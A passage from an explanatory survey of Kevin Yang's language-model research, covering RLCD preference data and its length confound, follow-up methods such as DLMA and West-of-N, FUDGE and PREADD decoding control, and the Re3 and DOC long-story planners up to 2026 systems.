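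Their preference model predicted the labels of unseen RLCD pairs 80% of the time, whereas Yang and colleagues' model agreed with people on 64% to 67% of helpfulness pairs. The two groups trained their models differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But one would expect a gap in this direction if the preference model had learned to tell the two prompts apart, including by features that people don't care about.

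Longer answers are often more informative, though, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and the judges did not simply prefer longer ones. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 117 tokens, but the judges preferred them only 52% of the time. Rewarding length without a penalty for drifting from the original model gave even longer answers (163 tokens) and a win rate of 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

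The problem also occurs with human labels. In WebGPT, a set of answers that people had compared by hand, only 2% of the reward gain was independent of length, a much smaller share than with RLCD. The share was higher, at 53%, for data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers.

Length also can't explain all of Yang and colleagues' results. On harmlessness prompts, RLCD's answers with 7B pairs were about as long as the untrained model's (67 and 68 tokens), yet GPT-4 preferred RLCD's 82.8% of the time. With 30B pairs, RLCD's outlines were longer than RLAIF's, averaging 139 tokens to 89, but GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's. Singhal and colleagues found no bias towards length in a harmlessness preference model they trained, though they used Anthropic's human-labelled data rather than RLCD's.

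So the objection is serious for helpfulness and much weaker for harmlessness. The large helpfulness win at 7B shows that RLCD produced answers judges liked, but it is poor evidence that the preference model had learned much about what makes an answer helpful.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, built directly on RLCD. Their method, DLMA, also uses opposite prompts to write the two answers, but it doesn't take for granted that the positive prompt produced the better one. The model that wrote the answers works out how likely each would be under each prompt. With $o_1$ from the positive prompt $p_+$ and $o_2$ from the negative prompt $p_-$, the score is

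$$R = \log\frac{\pi_0(o_1 \mid p_+)}{\pi_0(o_1 \mid p_-)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(o_2 \mid p_+)}{\pi_0(o_2 \mid p_-)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. Each logarithm is the reward that RLCD's preference model would learn from unlimited data, so DLMA computes directly what RLCD has to estimate from examples. DLMA then trains with DPO, adjusted so that pairs with a higher score must end up further apart.

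A small model judged its own text much better with this score than by reading both answers and choosing one, as in RLAIF. On pairs that Llama 2 7B had written, the sign of the score matched human judgments 79.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the model's direct choices. On answers from elsewhere, the score was right only 51.0% of the time, so it can't serve as a general judge.

With Llama 2 7B and a set of safety prompts, GPT-4 judged DLMA better than RLCD in 43% of comparisons and worse in 25%, with the rest ties. DLMA also won on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, and with the 13B model. The rescoring may not account for most of this advantage. DLMA beat a version of itself without the scores by 30% to 17%, and a version that used PPO instead of DPO by 42% to 15%. Liu and colleagues point out that a score for pairs is awkward to use with PPO, which needs a reward for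 each answer, so the second comparison may put PPO at a disadvantage. Even so, RLCD might have done better by training on its pairs with DPO, which Yang and colleagues had listed as something to try.

The same study supports RLCD's advantage over RLAIF. On the safety prompts, a public model rated the harmfulness of answers at 6.12 for RLAIF, 3.58 for context distillation and 3.32 for RLCD, where lower is better. The order was the same with the 13B model. Here too, context distillation alone achieved most of RLCD's improvement over RLAIF.

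*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) makes a comparison less favourable to RLCD. Its method samples 64 answers to a prompt from the model in training, and an existing preference model picks the best and the worst to form a new pair. Like RLCD, this avoids pairs that are close in quality. But both answers come from an ordinary prompt, so West-of-N avoids the mismatch between training and later scoring that Google's RMBoost study pointed out in RLCD.

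Pace and colleagues added pairs from each method to the same human-labelled data and found that West-of-N improved the preference models more than RLCD or RLAIF. It raised accuracy by up to about 2.3%, while doubling the human data raised it by roughly 1%. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.5% with 64 sampled answers, but fell to 70.2% with only two. This drop supports RLCD's premise that adding badly labelled pairs of answers of similar quality can be worse than adding none.

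West-of-N needs an initial preference model and works better when that model is good, while RLCD needs only a base model and two prompts. The methods can also be combined, and West-of-N improved preference models first trained on RLCD data.

### Pairs from stronger and weaker models

More recent work has applied the same labelling rule to pairs of models instead of pairs of prompts. Geng and colleagues tested it against the recipe for Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from many strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues took every preferred answer from a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, without rating any. The model they trained with DPO matched Tülu 3's average performance on 11 benchmarks. Generating the preferred answers took about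 6% of the original computation.

They also checked that the direction of the labels mattered. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B Llama model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it with the labels reversed lowered the score to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the expected direction, and some of the labels must have been wrong because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer.

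This result is more encouraging for labelling by source than Curci and colleagues' experiments, in which pairs from a fixed set of two models brought no average improvement. Together, the results suggest that labelling by source can work very well, but that a developer can't assume it will work for any two sources. Geng and colleagues' benchmarks also mostly test knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so the match with Tülu 3 is little evidence about harmlessness.

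*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related contrast to teach reasoning, but doesn't label pairs. The model attempts a maths or logic problem, and a program checks the final answer. The method then calculates how likely each token of the attempt would be if the model had first seen a correct solution, and if it had first seen a wrong one. The difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities adjusts how strongly training reinforces that token. Two of the researchers, Aiwei Liu and Lijie Wen, also worked on DLMA.

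Their reason for including wrong solutions is relevant to the purpose of RLCD's negative prompt. When they used only correct solutions, the effect on style words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" was about three times as large as the effect on numbers and mathematical symbols. The model was mostly learning to sound like someone who already knew the answer. Subtracting the effect of a wrong solution presented in the same format removed much of this stylistic effect. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the subtraction raised average maths accuracy from 74.8% to 78.4% and logic accuracy from 61.5% to 68.2%.

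This supports Yang and colleagues' advice to make the two prompts look as similar as possible, since a negative prompt can cancel only the habits that the positive prompt also brings out. In RLCSD, a program that checks the answer determines whether training encourages or discourages an attempt, and the contrast can change only how strongly. RLCD has no such safeguard for harmlessness or helpfulness, which no program can check, so a misleading contrast can push the model in the wrong direction.

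## Steering text as it is written and planning long stories

RLCD changes the model, but most of Yang's other language work leaves the model unchanged and controls what it writes during generation, at first individual words and later whole plots. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, token) and samples one from those probabilities. FUDGE and PREADD adjust the probabilities before the model samples.

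### FUDGE: predicting how a text will turn out

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, derive the adjustment from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text, quality}) \propto P(\text{quality} \mid \text{text + next word}) \times P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text})$$

The last factor is the model's ordinary prediction. The one before it comes from a small classifier, which takes the text so far plus a candidate word and estimates the chance that the finished text will have the wanted quality. Suppose the wanted quality is formality, and the model gives "want" a probability of 0.6 and "prefer" 0.4. If the classifier gives them 0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0.12 and 0.36, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75, so the model will now usually write "prefer".

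To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut off each labelled text at every possible point and gave all the fragments the label of the complete text. The classifier therefore learns to predict the label of a complete text from its beginning, which lets FUDGE prepare for a requirement several words ahead. In one poem, it had three syllables left and had to end on a rhyme for "fear". It wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell on the last syllable.

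The poem came from the first of three tests. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE used a separate classifier for each requirement and multiplied their probabilities. It succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task. Neither GPT-2 alone nor PPLM, an earlier control method that alters the model's internal activity, ever succeeded. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

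The second test was to keep text on a topic such as space or politics. People compared 420 pairs of passages, judged 74% of FUDGE's and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic, and rated FUDGE's slightly more fluent. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate all its passages, while PPLM took a few hours.

Results were weaker on the third test, translating informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. With a standard translation model, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and slightly raised the overlap with reference translations, from a BLEU score of 17.0 to 18.0. Rewriting the finished translations with a second model raised formality to 0.96, but the overlap fell to 7.9 because the rewrites often lost the original meaning. FUDGE preserves meaning better because it picks each word from the 200 that the translation model rates most likely.

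### PREADD: turning a prompt up, down or backwards

FUDGE needs labelled examples and a new classifier for each quality. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, use a prompt instead. They run the model twice at each step, once on the plain text and once with a prefix in front that describes some quality, and scale the difference between the two predictions:

$$P(\text{next word}) \propto P(\text{word} \mid \text{text}) \left(\frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{prefix, text})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{text})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

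By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets measures how much a word raises the probability that the text followed such a prefix, so the model in effect acts as its own classifier. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prefix's influence. At 0 the prefix has no effect, and at 1 this is ordinary prompting. Values above 1 exaggerate the influence, and negative values push the text away from what the prefix specifies.

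Suppose the model gives an insult probability 0.4 and a mild word 0.6. Adding a prefix that describes the text as offensive changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. With $\alpha = -1$, the insult's weight is $0.4 \times 0.4/0.8 = 0.2$ and the mild word's is $0.6 \times 0.6/0.2 = 1.8$, so their probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 2$, the insult's probability would rise to 0.96.

Negative values are useful because telling a base model what to avoid can backfire. Pei and colleagues gave Meta's OPT-6.7B the 1,000 most toxic openings from a standard dataset and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. The plain model averaged 0.375. Adding a prefix stating that the text was not offensive raised the average to 0.441. PREADD, using the opposite prefix with $\alpha = -1$, averaged 0.299, while FUDGE, with a classifier trained on the dataset's toxicity labels,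 averaged 0.355. On randomly chosen openings, the two methods did about equally well. On the most toxic openings, human raters called 43.8% of PREADD's continuations toxic, compared with 56.0% of the plain model's.

To measure gender bias, the researchers recorded how far the probability of a female pronoun was from one half in sentences about 40 occupations. PREADD reduced the average distance from 0.201 to 0.157. FUDGE made no difference, probably because 792 training examples were too few for its classifier. However, PREADD mostly just made female pronouns more likely, raising their probability for 33 of the 40 occupations. For carpenters it went from 0.11 to 0.22, which reduces the bias, but for hairdressers it went from 0.70 to 0.75. The plain model already favoured female pronouns for ten occupations, and PREADD pushed eight of these further from one half. The average improved because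 the plain model favoured male pronouns for most of the other occupations.

In the last test, the model had to continue a positive film review negatively, or the reverse. With $\alpha = 2$, PREADD succeeded 63% of the time when turning positive reviews negative, against 53% for FUDGE and 31% for an ordinary prompt. Results were similar when turning negative reviews positive. The text became less predictable to another language model, a rough sign of lower fluency. Values of $\alpha$ above about 2.5 or below about $-2.5$ tended to produce nonsense.

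### Control at each use and control by training

PREADD's formula has the same form as the formula for an ideally trained RLCD model. PREADD's prefix corresponds to the positive prompt, the text without the prefix to the negative prompt, and $\alpha$ to $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. Both methods exaggerate the difference between two prompts. PREADD does this word by word each time the model is used, while RLCD learns the difference over whole answers and trains it into the model.

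A PREADD user can change the strength of the control for each request, or combine PREADD with other controls, whereas changing RLCD's strength requires another training run. But both PREADD and FUDGE need the next-word probabilities, which are slow or impossible to get from many commercial models. Their control also lasts only as long as whoever runs the model keeps applying it, while RLCD's trained behaviour is part of the model a developer releases.

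Training can have side effects that steering a model as it writes avoids. In FUDGE's topic control experiments, the fine-tuned GPT-2 became repetitive, which Yang and Klein attributed to the texts it was trained on. RLCD's penalty for drift limits such side effects, although its harmlessness model still gave repetitive refusals.

Yang and colleagues also suggest using PREADD to soften the contrast between RLCD's prompts when a larger model generates the training pairs.

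### Planning a story before writing it

Steering towards a tone or topic is not enough to keep a long story coherent. In 2022, most automatic story systems wrote between five sentences and a couple of paragraphs. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could write more, but it could process only a limited amount of text at once. The simplest way to get a long story was a rolling window, in which the model wrote a passage, added it to the prompt and dropped the oldest text when space ran out. In the version that Yang's group tested, the prompt held at most 768 tokens of a story about four times as long. After a few passages, even the premise was gone from the prompt, and the model had only the last few hundred words to continue from.

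Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, divided the work into four stages modelled on how people write:

1. GPT-3 expands a short premise into a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline.
2. It drafts the story in short passages. The prompt for each contains the relevant character descriptions, the outline so far, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the last passage word for word.
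3. Two small models rank alternative drafts of each passage. One checks whether it follows from the story so far, and the other whether it fits the outline.
4. An editing stage keeps a list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation, looks for contradictions and tries to correct them.

The plan can help a story recover after the draft departs from it. In one example, a student, Shannon, was supposed to travel to the 19th century and fall in love with a man named Jaxon. The draft began in the present, with Jaxon proposing to Shannon's best friend. The story eventually returned to the romance and the time travel because later prompts repeated the outline.

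Re3's three-point outlines gave very little guidance for stories of over 2,000 words, and the system often skipped parts of even those outlines. Yang's next system, DOC (Detailed Outline Control), therefore works out more of the story in the outline. It splits each outline point into two to five smaller events, splits these again, and gives every event a setting and a list of characters. The resulting stories averaged about 3,500 words.

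A longer outline is also harder to follow, so DOC adds a version of FUDGE. Its classifier predicts from the beginning of a passage whether the passage matches a one-sentence summary. At first the classifier tended to classify any passage that started on topic as a match. Yang and colleagues fixed this by training it on passages that began correctly but continued with text from elsewhere in the same story. While drafting, DOC starts each event with no control and strengthens it until the text appears to have covered the event. Too much control made the writing narrow and repetitive.

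### What readers thought of the stories

For Re3, the researchers generated stories from 100 premises and paid three Mechanical Turk workers to compare each with a rolling-window story of similar length. The two baselines were plain GPT-3 and GPT-3 fine-tuned on passages from long stories. For DOC, three annotators from Surge AI compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words, taken from 20 stories per system. All the systems in the DOC comparison used Meta's OPT-175B because GPT-3's interface made word-by-word control impractical. Readers could approve both texts or neither, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

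| Comparison | Coherent plot | Faithful to premise or outline | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re3 against GPT-3 | 60.0% to 45.7% | 64.0% to 44.0% | 54.3% to 45.0% |
| Re3 against fine-tuned GPT-3 | 60.0% to 48.7% | 65.3% to 49.3% | 53.7% to 52.7% |
| DOC against OPT | 80.8% to 38.0% | 78.9% to 25.4% | 69.5% to 25.4% |
| DOC against Re3 | 67.6% to 45.1% | 65.3% to 37.1% | 60.1% to 39.4% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except Re3's on interest. In the first comparison, workers also took 83% of Re3's stories for human writing, but they said the same of 74% of plain GPT-3's, so they were probably not very good at telling human writing from machine writing.

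Planning and ranking mattered most in Re3. The full system gave 63.3% of stories a coherent plot, compared with 46.7% without the plan, and removing the ranking stage had a similar effect. Removing the editing stage made almost no difference. In a simplified test, the editing stage's contradiction detector scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the detector was right, the correction could introduce new mistakes.

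DOC's controller made stories follow their outlines more closely. Readers found 73.5% of passages faithful to the main outline with the controller, compared with 52.0% without it. The researchers also checked whether each of the smallest events in the outline happened at roughly the right point in the text. The controller raised the share that did from 37.8% to 58.5%, so the finished stories still left out or misplaced about two events in five. The controller may have made the stories slightly less interesting, though the sample was too small to be sure.

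DOC did best when people helped to plan. In 20 sessions, writers had 15 minutes to edit the outlines for each system. In 80% of responses they said DOC gave them more control, compared with 5% for Re3, and 75% would choose it again if they wanted a good story. Their reactions to the stories ranged from pleasure to disappointment.

Much of Yang's later work is on improving the outline. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning*, always expand the vaguest remaining event first, and readers found the pacing of the resulting stories more consistent 57% of the time. Lyu and colleagues record when each fact in an outline starts and stops being true, so that a character leaving a shop doesn't count as a contradiction. Chi, Yang and Klein (2024), in *THOUGHTSCULPT*, search through possible revisions of an outline. With GPT-3.5, their outlines scored 89.9%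 for interest, compared with 72.1% for a search method that couldn't revise. The scores came from a small model trained to tell outlines that GPT-3.5 wrote to be interesting from ones it wrote to be boring, so the evaluation used RLCD's way of labelling data.

RLCD's outlining task belongs to the same line of work. Yang and colleagues chose it because an outline needs long-range planning and has to be interesting, well formed and relevant to the premise. DOC uses many prompts and filters to produce a good outline, while RLCD is meant to train a model to write one when asked.

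### Long stories in 2026

Re3 and DOC are now mainly of historical interest. Current models can write stories several times as long as theirs in one go, and the length of the prompt is no longer the main obstacle. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had another model look for contradictions. GPT-5 averaged about one contradiction per 90,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one per 19,000. Mistakes about factual details and the order of events were most common, and longer stories had more of them.

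Many models also stop too early. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, many of them now old, matched the requested length reasonably well up to about 10,000 tokens but fell short of longer targets. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found the same problem in newer models. When asked for 10,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of that length on only 21% of first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%.

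Their own system writes stories of up to 100,000 words. It still begins with an outline and works chapter by chapter, but it also keeps a record of the characters, past events and unkept promises to the reader, such as an unexplained clue. The model updates the record after each chapter and can search or reread earlier chapters. The record resembles Re3's list of character facts, but the model is now good enough to use it well. At 100,000 words, DeepSeek's stories had 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words with this system and 11.8 with a running summary, while GPT-5.6 Luna's had 7.2 and 9.4. The new system's error rate was not much higher than in 10,000-word stories, and generating a novel-length story with DeepSeek cost about $1.32.

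These error rates are far higher than those Li and colleagues reported. Even at 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna writing in one go had about 8 contradictions, roughly 70 times GPT-5's rate in the earlier study. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the difference probably comes from the models that checked for contradictions. Comparisons within each study are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

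In 2022, Yang and colleagues called evaluation the greatest barrier to longer stories, because people had to read everything. Wan and Chen used models to judge consistency and quality. This makes it possible to test hundreds of long stories, but it doesn't show whether people would enjoy reading them. Even automatic judging is expensive at this length. *ConWriter* (2026), another recent system for keeping long stories consistent, cites the cost as a reason for testing on only 20 stories, the same number as DOC.
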